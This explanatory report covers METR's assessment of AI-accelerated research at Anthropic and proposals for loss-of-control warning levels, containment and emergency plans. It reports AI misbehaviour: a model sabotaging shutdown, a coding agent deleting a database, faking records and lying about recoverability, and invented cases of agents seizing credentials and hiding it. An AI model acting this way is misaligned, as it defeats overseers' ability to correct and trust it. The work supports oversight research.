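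Earlier versions defined the threshold differently. The October 2024 policy based it on whether the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow in one year by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic put the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 35², or very roughly 1,000-fold. The newer wording compares progress with the fastest sustained rate instead of an average, which makes the threshold harder to reach. It also requires more judgement, because Anthropic has to decide which period of progress counts as sustained and when AI began to contribute much.

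The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Under the 2025 versions, a model able to cause such an acceleration required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop states from stealing its weights. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to hold back models when it lacked adequate safeguards, and relied more on published risk reports and safety goals. METR now calls the threshold an "early warning threshold", which is a fair description because a company can cross it without having to stop.

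OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its lower level, "high", requires a model to be as useful to each researcher as a very good mid-career research engineer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. A company moving at twice its old pace would be at Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's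 critical speed. It might also have reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which doesn't specify a rate.

### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company's June essay. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

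Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, nevertheless thinks the eightfold figure implies a large gain in productivity. He calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree. His assumption about quality may also be a little generous, since many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and only about equal by the following summer.

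In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

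The company's tests avoid that problem but cover narrower work. In one, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

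Anthropic also tested the models' judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

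This evidence shows that AI does much of the work at Anthropic and is getting better at it. It cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which depends on how fast the models themselves improve. Faster coding may not speed up that improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who writes code eight times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run.

Public tests provide a little more information about the models. According to Anthropic's essay, the length of task that models can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. However, the task-length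 trend combines models from many companies and does not separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips.

### The February and August risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report gave inadequate evidence for it. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

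METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the company's case inadequate.

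They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. This is probably their most important criticism, because people could still be doing some of the research when progress became too fast for them to oversee. A survey question about whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such an acceleration.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research left out some important details.

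METR had read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

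The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not have known how small the margin was, and a small margin matters a lot when the threshold is set at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

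### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reached that view during a larger investigation, which it published the same day as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

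The investigators also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not ask to try those models. They dated each model from the day it became available to most employees. For studying acceleration, this date is better than the public launch date because a model can help build its successor long before customers see it, and some models are never released.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, or almost two years of earlier progress in one year. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a recent trend of 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.

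The estimate varies considerably with the method:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to turn benchmark results into an index. An index needs an assumption about how difficulty is distributed, because moving from 20% to 40% on a test may take more or less improvement than moving from 70% to 90%. Different assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence is therefore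 weaker than the interval alone suggests.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case some of the company's apparent acceleration is an error. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

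One unusually good model can look like a faster trend. A company might gain many points once by training a much larger model, then return to its old rate. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. The scores of newer, unreleased models kept rising quickly, which is evidence against a jump alone. Even dprkay's reading includes some lasting acceleration, but less than the threshold requires.

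METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable answers, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is uncertain how far this judgement extends to more open-ended work. The public version omits some of the evidence behind it.

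Anthropic had been publishing similar but lower figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. The card for a Haiku model had put it at about 1.7. He was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

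METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of its assessment to AI. This was a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Applied to the index, it gives a simple division. A pace of 1.9 exceeds the earlier rate by 0.9, of which AI would account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The remaining 0.18 would come from other causes, so without AI's contribution the pace would be:

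1 + 0.18 = 1.18, or about 1.2

If AI accounted for only half of the excess, the pace without it would be 1.45. Neither figure is a prediction of what would happen if Anthropic switched off its agents today, because its staff now organise their work around them. The calculation also combines a figure for progress since October 2025 (1.9) with one for the situation a year later (80%). METR thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year may have been lower.

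The investigators confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. Their interviews suggest how AI might have caused it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

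In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji votes to report that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up ten experiments in a day and find that none of them improves the model, so employees could work 12 times as fast while the company's progress doubled.

AI seems to contribute mostly by helping human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. So the company can be close to the threshold, or even past it, before recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has begun.

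### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, thought from her reading of the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

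These positions are close, and some of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If it had earlier sustained a rate 20% faster than METR's baseline, recent progress would be only about 1.6 times that rate. But AI may already have been helping by 2025, which would have raised METR's baseline and made the measured acceleration smaller than the true one.

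The policy's condition about causes is also ambiguous. If overall progress has doubled and AI is the main reason, Cotra would count the threshold as crossed. A stricter reader might require AI's contribution to double progress by itself. If AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, overall progress would then have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. METR's estimates are compatible with that figure but are centred below it.

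Cotra's reading seems closer to the wording, which requires only that it be plausible to attribute the acceleration to AI. The wording also covers progress that Anthropic expects, so the company need not measure a full doubling first. A statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold comes close to such an expectation, although "may" does not commit the company to one. The public evidence probably best supports METR's cautious view that Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold, but that the estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether it has.

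Whether the threshold has been crossed would matter less if safeguards tightened gradually, as the 2025 workshop recommended, because a laboratory moving at 1.9 times its old speed differs little in practice from one moving at 2.1 times.

### Faster researchers and slower chips

A doubling of overall progress implies that AI has sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra starts from the idea that effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find. The growth rates of the two parts therefore add up:

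g = a + c

Here g is the growth rate of effective compute, a is the part from better algorithms and c is the part from more training compute. If g doubles while c stays the same, a has to rise to 2a + c. That is three times its old value if algorithms and compute originally contributed equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup.

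Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and chips for experiments are about equally important, in which case the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Doubling that rate through labour alone would take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to keep adding labour to maintain the new pace. She concludes that the effect on labour might now be about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company.

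This is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but the agreement is not strong confirmation, because the polls were so informal and her result depends heavily on the role of chips. A 2.5-fold increase in discovery would require about four times as much labour if labour accounted for two thirds of the effect instead of half, and nearly 16 times as much if it accounted for one third. The exact number is less certain than the general conclusion that, when people have to wait for chips, a modest increase in overall progress requires a large increase in what they can do.

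In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November 2026. All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

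Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several ways. Even a method that assumed no further acceleration gave a date in the second half of 2027, while extending employees' reports about their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median to February 2027. Adding the condition that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026 made the predicted arrival later, because the model usually produced a steeper rise. Much of the data behind these dates comes from one company over about a year, so the agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data.

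Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will automate research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that automation is near, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI.

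Whether gains in capability shrink or grow over time depends on the strength of the loop. If each gain leads, after one trip round the loop, to another gain 0.8 times as large, together they add up to five times the original gain, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. If each new gain is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something else limits them. A company might see rapid progress for a while in both cases, and it could be hard to tell from a year of noisy benchmark scores which case applied.

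Davidson thinks capable AI now supplies much more research labour than he had believed. He is less sure that labour can keep raising total effort without a matching increase in chips. The doubling is evidence against the view that the scarcest input strictly limits progress. If that view were right, extra labour would have made little difference, because the growth of computing power has not accelerated. But chips could still become the limit later, once agents have made every other part of the work fast. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which a company cannot replace with thousands of small experiments.

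Anthropic has already met some limits. Code review is a bottleneck, and its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. In its June essay, the company also considered shortages of chips and electricity, and the possibility that larger training runs cannot produce good research judgement. It thought a stall unlikely because none of its measured trends had yet levelled off. That is reasonable evidence about the near future, but growth that follows an S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it starts to slow.

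*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. This would be among the most important findings if outsiders could check it, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Davidson's view that it "could go either way" therefore seems more appropriate than a confident forecast of an explosion or a stall. He also notes that full automation could make progress two or three times as fast without any further acceleration, and he doubts that society could handle even that.

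### Who controls the warning

Anthropic defined the threshold, produced most of the data and, under the terms of the assessment, could redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

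Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. The argument about rivals has some merit. If the report had explained which methods produced the acceleration, other companies could have copied them, and a warning about rapid progress would have caused more of it. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

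METR accepted less transparency in return for more access than it had expected. Without this arrangement, readers would have had only Anthropic's public wording from August. METR says they still have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the evaluators could not always draw firm conclusions, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic also limited the investigation by dropping a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

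The company's financial interests are harder to interpret. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Rapid progress could attract investors, so Anthropic had a reason to let METR publish its main conclusion. But evidence of danger could bring regulation or require expensive safeguards, so Anthropic also had a reason to describe the threshold as not yet reached. Its warning to investors, one of the clearest public warnings about runaway AI research, may deserve more weight than an ordinary blog post because misleading statements in a share filing can create legal liability.

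A warning like this has some value even when the company controls most of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and outsiders could use METR's figures to test whether his concern had a basis. Several forecasters changed their minds. But the public cannot use the same figures to establish that a company is still safely below its threshold, because the evidence the company withheld might be the most important.

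More independent arrangements are possible. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not. In his November article, he also supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company and read the full assessment. Government officials could see the redacted evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, which would answer much of McCandlish's objection. They would still need enough technical knowledge to interpret the evidence and the authority to act on it.

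They would also need to see it sooner. METR published its judgement about the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date to which it applied. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace during that time, it had made more than seven months' worth of progress by the old standard before the public learned that the company might already have passed the threshold.

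## Warning levels and emergency plans

Officials could make better use of a late or uncertain warning if they had already agreed how to respond. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the February 2026 report by the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes five warning levels above a normal baseline. The scale covers evidence from the whole industry, unlike a threshold that one company sets for itself. It is less specific about what should happen at each level, a subject that a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness addresses more closely.

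### How indications and warning works

American intelligence analysts developed the method, called indications and warning, in the early Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They first list the steps an adversary would probably take before attacking, such as building up equipment near a border. Each step is an indicator, and a report that one has happened is an indication. A single indication may mean little, since armies also move equipment for exercises, but several together can raise the warning level and set off a prepared response. Cybersecurity analysts do much the same with the steps they expect an intruder to take.

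To apply the method to loss of control, the report's three authors, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly, drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. They chose seven indicators:

| Indicator | Meaning | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications |
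| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily the target can be influenced |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, resistance to being switched off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining tools, access or help beyond what is allowed | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests |
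| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to fit the training | Good results in training, harm in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | Unlogged changes to the model, unexpected retraining |

The institute treats recursive self-improvement as a possible future form of drift. The category fits poorly, because a system could improve itself rapidly without becoming less safe, or at least without any visible decline in safety. Research agents also routinely edit training code, so only an unlogged change would be much of a warning sign.

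The report matches 11 documented cases to the indicators. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. None of the 11 is classed as unauthorised resource acquisition, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published in August, applies that label to a hacking exercise in which Claude entered real computer systems. It also describes the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of the same dynamic. The institute therefore had a suitable indicator on its list before the incidents occurred, though with seven categories this broad, at least one was likely to fit.

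Military analysts can check their indicators against past wars, but there has been no comparable loss of control over AI. The institute acknowledges that hard evidence of AI's potential for it does not yet exist. So nobody knows how often these behaviours would precede a disaster, or how often they would occur without one.

### The five levels

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0: baseline | AI systems operate normally, with no indications in research, testing or real use |
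| 1: low | Indications appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or incidents occur in real use but remain isolated and sporadic |
| 3: high | Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern; two or more indicators occur together in one system; or sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
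| 4: severe | Incidents in real use are widespread; three or more indicators converge in one case; there is evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm has occurred; or systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5: emergency | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale; or a system has successfully pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

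The wording leaves it unclear whether an incident must meet several of the Level 4 conditions or only one. This affects how to classify a 2025 incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database. According to the institute, the agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that the deletion could not be undone. The institute connects this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. These three indicators belong to Level 4, as do the concealment and measurable harm in this case. But the incident was also isolated and people quickly contained it, which fits Level 2.

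Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse what is happening. By that test, the deleted database belongs at Level 2 or 3. The test would be more useful if it were part of the criteria themselves, because the levels currently combine how common the incidents are with how bad they are. The scale by Stix and colleagues avoids this problem by grading only severity and persistence, although it is less informative about evidence that accumulates before any serious harm.

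Developers, companies that use AI and independent researchers would have to supply the evidence. Developers would then strengthen their safeguards, and policymakers would use the warning level to decide when to intervene. However, the report does not name a body that would set an official level, and it leaves detailed responses to later publications. Cold War analysts worked for the governments that acted on their warnings, whereas much of the evidence about AI is in the logs of companies that could lose money if the level rose.

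### Three invented incidents

Suppose nobody has observed any indications yet. Then a research agent in an isolated test edits the script that would end its run, because it has not finished its task. This is self-preservation, but only in a controlled test, so the level rises to 1. The developer might repeat the test with clearer instructions, tell other developers, and check its deployed agents for the same behaviour.

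A month later, an agent doing ordinary research finds an employee's credentials and uses them to start an unapproved training run. This is a Level 2 incident because the agent acquired resources without permission in real use, but the incident is isolated. The developer stops the run, secures the partly trained model, replaces the credentials, searches its logs for similar runs and informs the government.

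A second company then discovers that one of its agents has done the same thing and altered the records to make the run look approved. There is now a consistent pattern across different deployments, and one system has shown both unauthorised resource acquisition and deception. Either fact would be enough for Level 3. Both companies might suspend their agents' permission to start training runs. Officials might ask other developers to search their records and prepare to isolate any affected computers.

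The altered records are also evidence of concealment, which is a criterion for Level 4. If the second company can stop the agent and restore the records, Level 3 is probably right. If the agent has already sent the new model to machines that the company cannot identify, the damage may be irreversible and the case for Level 4 is much stronger. The company might need days to find out which case applies, and would have to choose a response in the meantime.

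### What RAND found missing

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Researchers found that governments and developers had no common way to detect uncontrolled autonomous AI development. Experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to it and which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited checks by independent evaluators. A model might also behave differently in public use than it had in tests. Open models were even harder to monitor because anyone could modify them with little oversight.

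Even a clear detection might not have led to action, because companies' safety frameworks handled escalation differently and no clear threshold determined when an incident became an emergency. For example, when Hugging Face was attacked a year later, it reported the attack to the local police before knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Local police seem poorly placed to coordinate the shutdown of another company's AI agents.

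RAND considered ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential for containing an AI system but possibly insufficient. Containment could fail altogether if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

RAND recommends that governments agree with developers on a definition and criteria for detection, track large computing resources, and consider making companies report risks and incidents. Governments should also give employees protected channels for disclosing problems. Developers should improve their tests, write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments and developers should both strengthen the security of model weights and coordinate across borders.

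The institute's scale partly answers the request for shared criteria. RAND's request for practice is at least as important, since an escalation procedure that looks complete may fail when someone has to be reached by phone at night. But Somani and colleagues do not set the emergency threshold, and a government could adopt most of their recommendations without deciding who has the authority to switch off a data centre.

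### Containing a model before and after it spreads

It is easiest to prepare for containment before deployment. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, notes that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks. It therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan that describes what to do with it during those weeks.

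At first, the developer might only need to suspend one agent's access. It can revoke the agent's credentials, stop its programs and preserve the logs, all on its own computers. If other agents might be involved, the developer may have to suspend the whole model, which interrupts its own research and the work of customers who depend on the model. A hospital that uses the model would need another way to do the same work.

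Isolating a network or shutting down a data centre affects people unconnected to the incident. The developer may rent the computers from a cloud provider, which has other customers and will want to know who will pay. If copies of the AI are running in several countries, each government would have to act, and one that doubts the danger could refuse.

The most drastic emergency measures would affect much more than AI companies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. In the most extreme cases, its framework includes shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. Losing power could endanger people on life support, so a mistaken shutdown might do more harm than many of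 the incidents it was meant to stop.

Spreading makes every one of these steps less reliable. Suppose that a model has made 100 copies of itself and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of finding them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. If a surviving copy then doubled every three days, there would be more than 1,000 copies after a month. Closing data centres would also do little about copies on household devices. For these reasons, Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before normal service resumes. He warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies behind and start again once people relaxed.

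He also recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. An accident, such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise, should trigger automatic circuit breakers that stop the process and allow a quick reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading. If a system deliberately resists control, people should authorise countermeasures, escalate them as necessary and maintain them until they have verified that the threat is gone.

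It may be unclear at first which kind of incident it is. A sensible default would be the rule Ginns and colleagues proposed for frozen runs, under which monitors can stop the work automatically but only a person can restart it.

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined last resorts for stopping an uncontrolled AI and found that every option had significant limitations and risks. He considered shutting down the internet and setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse's effect on AI systems would be highly uncertain because some equipment is shielded, and the explosion could destroy critical infrastructure and risk starting a nuclear war.

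Gruetzemacher favors building resilience. He proposes that energy systems have physical shutdown controls that an AI could not override, and that there be better backup supplies of food, medicine and power. The backups would save lives in a shutdown. With them in place, leaders might also be more willing to order a shutdown in time, because they would expect the harm to be manageable.

### Unfamiliar behaviour, false alarms and speed

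Indicators drawn from known behaviour may miss something new. The institute accepts this and writes that "unknown unknowns" dominate the risk. It recommends continuous monitoring after deployment because fixed tests will not be enough for models that adapt. Monitoring can reveal unfamiliar behaviour, but someone still has to recognise that it matters. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argued that companies had moved quickly to lock down their agents after that summer's incidents but that detection had not kept pace.

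A warning scale can also be too sensitive. The February report counts insecure code as an indication of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 files written by AI. Insecure code is a real problem, but treating it as evidence of loss of control could keep the level permanently raised. The criteria also set no period after which an old incident stops counting. Read literally, they rule out a return to Level 0, because researchers have already documented indications in laboratories.

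When a danger is rare, false alarms are hard to avoid even with good screening. If one report in 10,000 concerns an agent that is escaping control, and a monitor flags 99% of such reports and 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. After investigating that many false alarms, officials might be slow to investigate the next alarm.

The institute's scale reduces this risk somewhat by giving more weight to patterns and combinations than to single events. Tkeshelashvili worries more about the opposite mistake, that people will dismiss behaviour in real products as "glitches" and lose control too gradually to notice. Both mistakes seem plausible, and a company could make them at the same time by ignoring the kind of small incident that later turns out to matter.

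Some indicators are also open to interpretation. Two analysts can agree that an agent made an unexpected network connection but disagree about whether it was scheming, because that requires a judgement about hidden goals. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that the AI safety community largely read the summer's incidents as a crisis of alignment, and proposes a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A shared scale would not settle this disagreement, but it would work better if the levels depended mainly on actions that both groups could verify.

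Speed may be the most serious difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days, so a committee that reviewed the evidence once a month could have missed it entirely. The institute concedes that by Level 4, AI systems may already be in use on a large scale, and there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain them. It proposes acting at the lower levels, while people can still change course. Automatic circuit breakers would help with the fastest incidents because they do not need anyone to agree on a level first. The warning scale seems better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to require stronger security across the industry.

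### Rehearsals and government plans

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Washington in which participants played US agencies and foreign governments receiving ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that one participant concluded there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered every possibility. In separate RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, as well as rapid technical analysis and more resilient infrastructure.

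*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how the governments of Germany, the Netherlands and France rehearsed a related crisis that year. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for cyberattacks. The exercises were good practice for making decisions under pressure, but they are only indirect evidence about warning levels for loss of control, because the scenario centred on people misusing a model.

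Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI said its teams worked through a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning Curi describes concerns how to educate members of Congress, which may help the companies after a disaster but would not contain one.

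Some official plans are further along than others. A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents with companies, as described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. But the think tank CNAS (2025) found that the government's broader AI Action Plan was a high-level blueprint that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. A bill to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

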